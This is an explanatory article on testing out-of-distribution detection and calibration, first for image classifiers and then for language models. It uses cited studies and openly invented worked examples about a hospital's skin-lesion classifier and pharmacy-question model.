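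Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, compared a classifier's confidence with perplexity on 14 pairs of text datasets. Perplexity measures how badly a language model trained on the same texts as the classifier predicts the words of a new text. Two of the pairs tested new classes, and the other 12 tested much the same task on texts from another source. Confidence was better at detecting the new texts in both new-class pairs, and perplexity was better in 11 of the other 12. The table gives AUROCs for five of the pairs.

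| Training texts | Test texts | Confidence | Perplexity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 5 topics | News, 36 other topics | 0.789 | 0.602 | New classes |
| Wikipedia, 4 classes | Wikipedia, 10 other classes | 0.888 | 0.754 | New classes |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | 0.575 | 0.987 | +0.6 points |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.859 | 0.989 | −9.3 points |
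| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs, other genres (MNLI) | 0.756 | 0.967 | −12.2 points |

Perplexity separated business reviews from film reviews almost perfectly, yet the film-review classifier was slightly more accurate on the business reviews, so it was right that its confidence hardly changed. Across the 12 pairs with a new source, I calculated the rank correlation between the AUROC and the fall in accuracy from the paper's figures. It is 0.83 for confidence and 0.20 for perplexity. These correlations are rough because the pairs reuse six datasets, but they suggest that confidence tracked the errors, while perplexity mostly tracked the change of source.

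*ImageNet-OOD* shows that the better of two methods can change even when the pictures stay the same. For separating new classes from known ones, a network's largest raw output had an average AUROC of 0.805, and plain confidence had 0.798. When the researchers also counted misclassified known pictures as cases to catch, confidence did better, with 0.869 against 0.841. The largest raw output had the higher AUROC in the first comparison because it ranked the network's own mistakes as more familiar than confidence did, not because it ranked new classes as less familiar. That improves the result on a complement test, but a hospital trying to find errors needs the opposite.

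There is less later evidence, but it mostly agrees. In Krumpl and colleagues' 2026 study, GRAM was good at detecting outliers but no better than chance at finding errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitoring to vision-based landing, describes outlier detection as at best a rough proxy for finding errors. Krumpl and colleagues used ResNet-50 networks, so it is less certain how much rankings change for much larger pretrained models.

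### Why the results should stay separate

Merging the two test sets can make the worse classifier look better. Suppose one classifier separates vascular lesions from hospital A's photographs with an AUROC of 0.90, and hospital B's photographs from hospital A's with an AUROC of 0.58, because its errors and uncertainty rise only moderately there. Another classifier responds only to the camera, and its AUROCs are 0.50 and 0.98. If the engineers put the 100 vascular lesions and hospital B's 600 photographs into a single OOD set, the results are:

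First classifier: (600 × 0.58 + 100 × 0.90) / 700 ≈ 0.63

Camera-sensitive classifier: (600 × 0.98 + 100 × 0.50) / 700 ≈ 0.91

The camera-sensitive classifier appears far better although it cannot detect vascular lesions at all.

The two kinds of test can easily end up under one heading. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a table by Sale and colleagues lists both SVHN and CIFAR-10.2 as OOD datasets. Unlike SVHN, CIFAR-10.2 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. Miller and colleagues explain that its makers closely followed the procedure used for CIFAR-10 and drew on the same larger collection of pictures, so the main difference is how people filtered them.

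Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.998 on CIFAR-10.2, compared with 0.760 on SVHN. An AUROC of 0.998 would be excellent on a complement test, but CIFAR-10.2 is a related test. At that score, a cut-off that flags 5% of the original test pictures would flag at least 96% of the new ones. *Deephys* (2023), a paper on a tool for debugging neural networks, reports that performance is about 10% lower on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10, so a typical network would classify most of the flagged pictures correctly.

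The *Deephys* analysis also found that individual units in the network responded to almost the same features in both datasets, and that CIFAR-10.2 had many more mislabelled and difficult pictures. This makes the near-perfect separation surprising. A difference in how the researchers prepared the two sets, such as how they scaled pixel values, might explain it, but that is a guess. Sale and colleagues' main conclusion, that three measures of uncertainty perform similarly, does not depend on this result, and the scores for all three were within 0.002 of each other on CIFAR-10.2.

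### Whether to detect the change or the errors

Guérin and colleagues argue that monitors should be judged by the errors they catch. To support this, they simulated a perfect detector of changed data, which flags every changed picture and no others. When the changed pictures showed new classes, every flagged answer was wrong, but the detector still missed more than 7% of all errors in at least half the experiments, because networks also misclassify unchanged pictures.

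On distorted pictures, the perfect detector missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many right answers. For example, when Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of CIFAR-10 pictures, accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. A detector that flagged all the brightened pictures would discard about four right answers for every error. They add that there is no objective brightness at which a picture becomes OOD, whereas an answer can be checked against the right label. For this reason, *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose a monitor's cut-off, also treats the monitor's task as detecting errors rather than OOD pictures.

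In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) argue for detecting the change itself. Their benchmark, BROAD, covers new classes, deliberate attacks, computer-generated pictures, corrupted pictures and pictures of objects from several classes. An operator may want to know about an attack even if it failed, or that a picture is artificial even if the classifier labelled it correctly. They also argue that flagging a picture can be easier than labelling it correctly, and that some pictures, such as one of a dog beside a cat, have no single correct label.

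BROAD has two scoring schemes for attacks and corruptions. Shift detection treats every changed picture as a case to flag. Error detection compares changed pictures that the network got wrong with unchanged pictures that it got right.

The error-detection scheme leaves out the changed pictures that the network got right. In the hospital example, it would compare the 150 errors at hospital B with the 540 right answers at hospital A. A monitor that flagged every photograph from hospital B would get a perfect score, even though it discarded 450 right answers. The engineers should therefore compare the wrong answers at hospital B with the right answers at hospital B.

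BROAD's shift-detection results also show that a detector can work well on one kind of shift and poorly on another. With a ResNet-50, ViM was the best method for detecting new classes, with an AUROC of 0.816, but scored 0.490 on pictures with several classes. Plain confidence was among the weaker methods on new classes, at 0.673, but the best on pictures with several classes, at 0.675.

Guérin and colleagues have the better argument about the confidence attached to each diagnosis. But measuring errors requires labels, and hospital B may need months to supply them. An alarm for changed data needs no labels from hospital B, so the hospital can use it from the first day to decide whether to collect labels. The hospital should not treat the alarm as evidence that the diagnoses are wrong.

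### A completed report form

The form below uses Farquhar and Gal's names for the four types of distribution, but its fields differ from those in their template. It describes a classifier whose uncertainty rises on vascular lesions but not enough at hospital B. The figures are invented and continue those from earlier sections.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Six-class skin-lesion classifier, trained on 6,000 photographs from hospital A |
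| Pretraining | Everyday photographs, with no known medical pictures |
| Uncertainty score and cut-off | Confidence below 0.9, fixed on hospital A's validation photographs |
| Training seeds | Five; results are averages |
| In-distribution data | 600 held-out photographs of other patients at hospital A |
| In-distribution result | Accuracy 90%; average confidence 0.91; ECE 0.01; 30% flagged |
| Complement data | 100 vascular lesions from hospital A, a type withheld from training and validation |
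| Complement result | AUROC 0.88 ± 0.04 (range over seeds 0.86 to 0.90); average confidence 0.54; 92% flagged |
| Related data | 600 photographs of the same six types from hospital B, with different cameras, lighting and patients |
| Related result | Accuracy 75%; average confidence 0.88; ECE 0.13; AUROC for wrong against right answers 0.68; 40% flagged; 15% of the rest wrong |
| Transformed data | No test |
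| Synthetic data | No test |
| Settings changed after testing | None |
| Open problem | Hospital A's doctors have not yet relabelled hospital B's photographs |
| What the results support | The classifier flags most vascular lesions at hospital A and is overconfident by hospital B's labels |
| What they do not support | Claims about other new lesion types, other hospitals or "OOD data" in general |

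If relabelling later changes the accuracy at hospital B, the engineers should report both the old and new values, with the labelling rule used for each.

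## Applying the tests to language models

The engineers at hospital A could withhold vascular lesions because they controlled the training photographs. Developers pretrain large language models on huge amounts of text and often don't disclose what it contains. A hospital that uses such a model can rarely confirm that the pretraining text lacks a topic. Even with full access to the text, it would have to search for paraphrases and translations as well as exact copies.

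Suppose the hospital wants a model that answers questions about medicines. It downloads a language model and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on 5,000 four-option questions from the national pharmacy exam. It then uses another 1,000 exam questions to fit an estimator, a small program that predicts whether each of the model's answers is right.

### Three kinds of distance

A new question can be far from the pretraining data, the fine-tuning data or the data used to build the estimator. A question from a foreign pharmacy exam is not among the hospital's 5,000 questions, but the pretraining text may include it and its answer. A medicine approved last month is probably missing from all three datasets. If the 1,000 estimator questions covered only heart medicines, a question about antibiotics would be new only to the estimator.

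A language model need not be uncertain about a question unlike its fine-tuning data, because it may have learned the answer in pretraining. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but from 38.7% to 84.2% on working out the output of a randomly generated logic circuit. Leaving a topic out of fine-tuning would therefore remove little knowledge on ARC-Challenge but could remove a lot on the circuit task.

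### What to score

For multiple-choice questions, the engineers can take the probability the model gives each option and rescale the four probabilities to add up to 1. Entropy, AUROC and calibration then work as they did for the skin-lesion classifier.

Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, used probabilities of this kind to compare eight language classifiers. Their English test was a complement test, which used voice commands outside the known categories. Their Danish and Finnish tests were related tests. The Danish one moved from news to tweets, and the Finnish one to sources such as hospital records and poetry. They measured whether uncertainty was higher on the new texts and whether it rose with the model's loss.

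The two measures can disagree. On the Danish name-finding task, a small network trained from scratch had an AUROC of 0.50 between news and tweets, so its uncertainty did not rise. But its accuracy was 93% on news and 92% on tweets, and its uncertainty about single words followed the loss almost equally well on both. The network was poor at finding names in either source, but the AUROC of 0.50 is not evidence of that.

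Free-text answers are harder to score because the same answer can be worded in many ways, and the probability is split among them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) found that perplexity was an unreliable sign of unfamiliar input for models that summarise and translate, so they used distances in the network's feature space instead. Arora and colleagues had already shown with their text pairs that perplexity and confidence detect different kinds of change.

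Many commercial services don't provide probabilities, so researchers often ask the model to state its confidence as a number, but that number can mean different things. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) told 14 models to report a confidence of 0 whenever they declined to answer. Depending on the model, they did so in only 6.9% to 79.6% of those cases. Some models usually reported about 0.95 instead, which probably expressed confidence in the decision to decline. Averaging those numbers would make a suitably cautious model look overconfident.

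Another score is agreement among sampled answers. The engineers ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and calculate the share of answers that match the most common one. If six of eight match, agreement is 0.75. A model that repeats the same wrong answer every time looks certain, as does an ensemble whose members share a mistake.

### Probes on new datasets

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a language model's internal activations whether the model's answer is right. It is trained on labelled examples, so it has its own training distribution and may fail on new questions even if the model answers them well.

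The evidence on whether probes transfer between question sets is mixed. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B and found that they did poorly on other question sets. In *DUD* (2026), a probe for a Qwen2.5 model was trained on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and had an AUROC of 0.829 on another such set, TriviaQA. This was less than 2% below the result of a probe trained on TriviaQA itself.

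*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) suggests that how well a probe transfers depends on how similar the datasets are. It tested probes on a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. The probes transferred well between two collections of mathematics problems, were less well calibrated on harder competition problems, and did not transfer reliably from logic to mathematics. HotpotQA and TriviaQA are fairly similar, so the good result in *DUD* may not hold when the subject changes.

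A probe can also find information that the model's answers don't express. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' activations indicate whether a problem has a solution, although the models often answer unsolvable problems. The hospital should therefore report the probe's result separately from the confidence that users see.

### Events after the training cut-off

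The most natural complement test uses questions about events after the training cut-off, the date at which a model's training text ends. The developer's stated date is only a rough guide. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that responded that it had no information about anything from November 2023 onward. When given a hint that its cut-off was in that month, it gave details of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that was not announced until 8 November. Later training on users' preferences can also add newer information.

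The engineers can estimate the cut-off from the model's answers. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) sets a threshold halfway between the model's accuracy on events from 2015 to 2020 and the accuracy expected from guessing. If a model gets 85% of the older four-option questions right, the threshold is 55%. The estimated cut-off is the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above the threshold. The model can still know some events from later quarters, so the engineers should leave a gap of several months between the estimated cut-off and the first test question.

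Testers should also check that the later questions aren't simply harder. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), models forecast events from before and after their training cut-offs, with instructions to ignore anything they knew about the earlier ones. Their average Brier score was 0.11 on the earlier events and 0.24 on the later ones, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Human forecasters scored 0.232 and 0.243 on the same two groups, so difficulty cannot explain the jump.

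A bigger weakness is that a model can often answer a question about something new correctly. *LLMLagBench* (2025) gives the example of asking which of two named tennis players won a semi-final, where a guess is right half the time. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), Claude Sonnet averaged 0.77 on multiple-choice questions from before its cut-off and 0.72 on later ones, without web search. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.67 and 0.57. High confidence would have been justified on many of the later questions, so the engineers have to measure errors as well as uncertainty, as in a test on a withheld region of input.

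Some models also refuse far more readily than others. *LLMLagBench* found that refusal rates after the cut-off ranged from 13% for Gemma 3-4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. *TiEBe* (2025), which tests knowledge of world events, found that Sabiá-3 refused unusually often even on events from before its cut-off. A high refusal rate on new events is therefore good evidence of rising uncertainty only if the rate on older events is much lower.

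### Invented entities

Asking about an invented medicine avoids the problem of undisclosed training data, since no text can contain the right answer. The engineers still have to check that the name isn't in use. A strange name may also reveal that the medicine is invented, so they should ask the same questions about rare but real medicines for comparison.

Şenol and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,000 questions in August 2026, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. A quarter of the questions concerned invented people, places and works, and the rest were divided equally among events after the cut-off, obscure facts and documents with a missing value. The share of all questions that a model declined or answered with a qualification ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4o mini to 86.1% for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

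They scored each model from 0 to 1 by combining this share with how well the model avoided unqualified false answers and how well its stated confidence was calibrated. Scores on invented entities ranged from 0.106 to 0.932. Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on invented entities but eleventh on documents with a missing value, while Nova Pro ranked tenth on invented entities and first on the documents. Good behaviour on one kind of missing information is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour on another.

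A model that declined to answer nearly everything would also do well on most of this score. Şenol and colleagues checked for this in the documents by restoring the missing values, which the models could then nearly always find. The hospital needs a similar check with questions about common medicines.

### Unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones include questions with false premises, unknown answers or missing details, such as a question about how much medicine to give a dog that leaves out the dog's weight. For some datasets, the researchers deleted the background from mathematics and science problems and kept only the final question. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Another language model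 judged whether each response was an abstention, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. To isolate the effect of training for reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They often expressed doubt in their written working but still gave a definite final answer. Instructions that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model. These results suggest that training for reasoning may reduce abstention, but they can't be used to rank current models because the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

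A question can be unanswerable even when its subject is familiar to the model. The model may have learned a great deal about dogs and doses, but more training would not supply the dog's missing weight. Much of this uncertainty is aleatoric. *AbstentionBench* is a useful test of whether a model declines to answer when it should, but only some of its questions, such as those about recent events, test how it behaves beyond its training data.

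### A topic withheld from fine-tuning

The hospital can also remove every question about antibiotics from its 5,000, fine-tune the model again and test it on antibiotics. Of the four complement tests, only this one lets the hospital verify what it left out. But the pretraining text discusses antibiotics, so the model may still answer correctly, in which case it should stay confident. The test works best when fine-tuning supplies nearly all the knowledge, as with the hospital's internal drug codes.

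### Another exam, field, language or period

A related test keeps the question format and changes the source. Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on OpenBookQA, a set of about 5,000 four-option questions on elementary science, and tested it on five subjects from MMLU, a broader collection of exams. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with temperature scaling and with Bayesian methods, including BLoB, which estimates the uncertainty of the weights during fine-tuning, and the Laplace approximation, which estimates it afterwards. The last four columns give the expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over four training runs.

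| Questions | Accuracy, ordinary | Ordinary | Temperature scaling | BLoB | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 92.4% | 0.056 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.071 |
| Biology | 83.4% | 0.116 | 0.082 | 0.050 | 0.119 |
| Chemistry | 71.3% | 0.182 | 0.116 | 0.139 | 0.098 |
| Computer science | 67.8% | 0.224 | 0.131 | 0.166 | 0.098 |
| Mathematics | 58.1% | 0.256 | 0.134 | 0.168 | 0.136 |
| Physics | 57.3% | 0.310 | 0.169 | 0.223 | 0.121 |

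BLoB was the best method on biology, the subject with the smallest drop in accuracy. On the other four subjects, temperature scaling beat it with a fraction of the computation. The Laplace method had the highest error on the original questions and the lowest on three of the harder subjects. This method may simply lower confidence everywhere, as adding texture pictures to the calibration data probably did for image classifiers.

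Samplawski and colleagues consider this a poor out-of-distribution test because the results depend heavily on what the model knew from pretraining. That is a good objection to using it to measure unfamiliarity. It is still informative as a related-distribution test, since the model's confidence should match its accuracy wherever its knowledge came from.

The researchers prefer a test that changes only how a problem is presented. The logic circuits can appear as diagrams made of text characters or as formulas. When the researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on diagrams, its accuracy was 84.1% on diagrams and 83.1% on formulas, but its ECE rose from 0.024 to 0.092. When they fine-tuned it on formulas instead and tested it on diagrams, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 62.5% and ECE rose from 0.031 to 0.126. So calibration can get worse even when accuracy barely changes, and the result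 depends on which format the model was fine-tuned on.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) covers a change of field by testing three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. Its combined score averages agreement and stated confidence. The table gives AUROCs for separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Field | Stated confidence, 1 answer | Stated confidence, 8 answers | Agreement, 8 answers | Combined, 2 answers |
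|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Other science and technical subjects | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Combining the two scores with two answers worked better than using either score alone with eight answers. The combined score worked best in mathematics, the main subject of these models' reasoning training. Del and colleagues link this result to the training, which is plausible, but the fields also differ in question format and difficulty. The single stated confidence was better in the other sciences than in mathematics.

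*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers improved accuracy but made calibration outside the training field worse than in the original model. Training on confidence can help, but it does not always improve both calibration and the ranking of errors. In *CALIBER* (2026), which trained models on mathematics and tested them on science and general knowledge, some rival methods ranked errors slightly better than the paper's own method but had higher calibration error.

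Changing the language also tests the estimator. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted estimators on some languages and tested them on others. The best version had an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's raw probabilities. Another version, which relied on those probabilities, was well calibrated on familiar data but worse calibrated than the raw probabilities on mathematics questions from a different dataset.

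Each of these changes has a weakness. Another exam may be online with its answers, so the model may have memorised it. Another field may be harder. Translation can introduce mistakes, and a correct answer about prescribing rules in one country may be wrong in another. Questions from an earlier period are more likely to be in the pretraining text. Questions from a later period may fall after the cut-off, which would turn the related test into a complement test.

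### A worked example

For the related-distribution test of its pharmacy model, the hospital chooses 500 questions from a foreign exam in the same language. The exam took place after the model's cut-off, so the pretraining text should not contain its questions, but the questions cover only older medicines. Local pharmacists remove any whose answers depend on national rules.

For the complement test, the hospital writes 200 questions about medicines approved after the cut-off and 200 about invented ones. Many medicine names reveal something about the medicine. The ending "-gliptin", for example, marks a family of diabetes medicines. Pharmacists who have not heard of the new medicines therefore try the first 200 questions, and the hospital puts the ones they can work out in a separate group. It gives the invented medicines names without such endings.

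The hospital uses the probability of the chosen option as confidence and leaves the estimator out at first. The results are invented.

| Questions | Number | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| National exam, held out | 500 | 85% | 0.86 |
| Foreign exam | 500 | 75% | 0.84 |
| New medicines, answer can be worked out | 100 | 80% | 0.82 |
| New medicines, answer cannot be worked out | 100 | 28% | 0.56 |
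| Rare real medicines | 200 | 70% | 0.72 |
| Invented medicines | 200 | No right answer | 0.48 |

On the foreign exam, the fine-tuned model's confidence is 9 percentage points too high. To find out why, the hospital runs the original model, before fine-tuning, on the same questions. That model gets 74% right with an average confidence of 0.76. The foreign questions alone don't explain the overconfidence, so fine-tuning on the national exam is the likely cause.

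Across all the questions about new medicines, the model's accuracy is 54% and its average confidence is 0.69. Its confidence is justified when the medicine's name helps, so almost all of this 15-point gap comes from the questions where the name doesn't help. On those questions, accuracy is close to the 25% expected from guessing, and confidence is twice the accuracy.

The model is less confident about invented medicines than about rare real ones, so it responds to missing knowledge. But its confidence on invented medicines is still 0.48, nearly double the minimum of 0.25, and a doctor could mistake that for weak evidence that one of the four false answers is correct.

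The hospital then adds its estimator and repeats every test. Suppose the estimator separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.80 on the national exam but only 0.62 on the foreign one, where the model's own confidence scores 0.72. In that case, the estimator has learned something specific to the national exam, and the hospital should use the model's own confidence for foreign questions. The hospital knows when new medicines were approved, so it can simply send questions about them to a pharmacist, regardless of the model's confidence.
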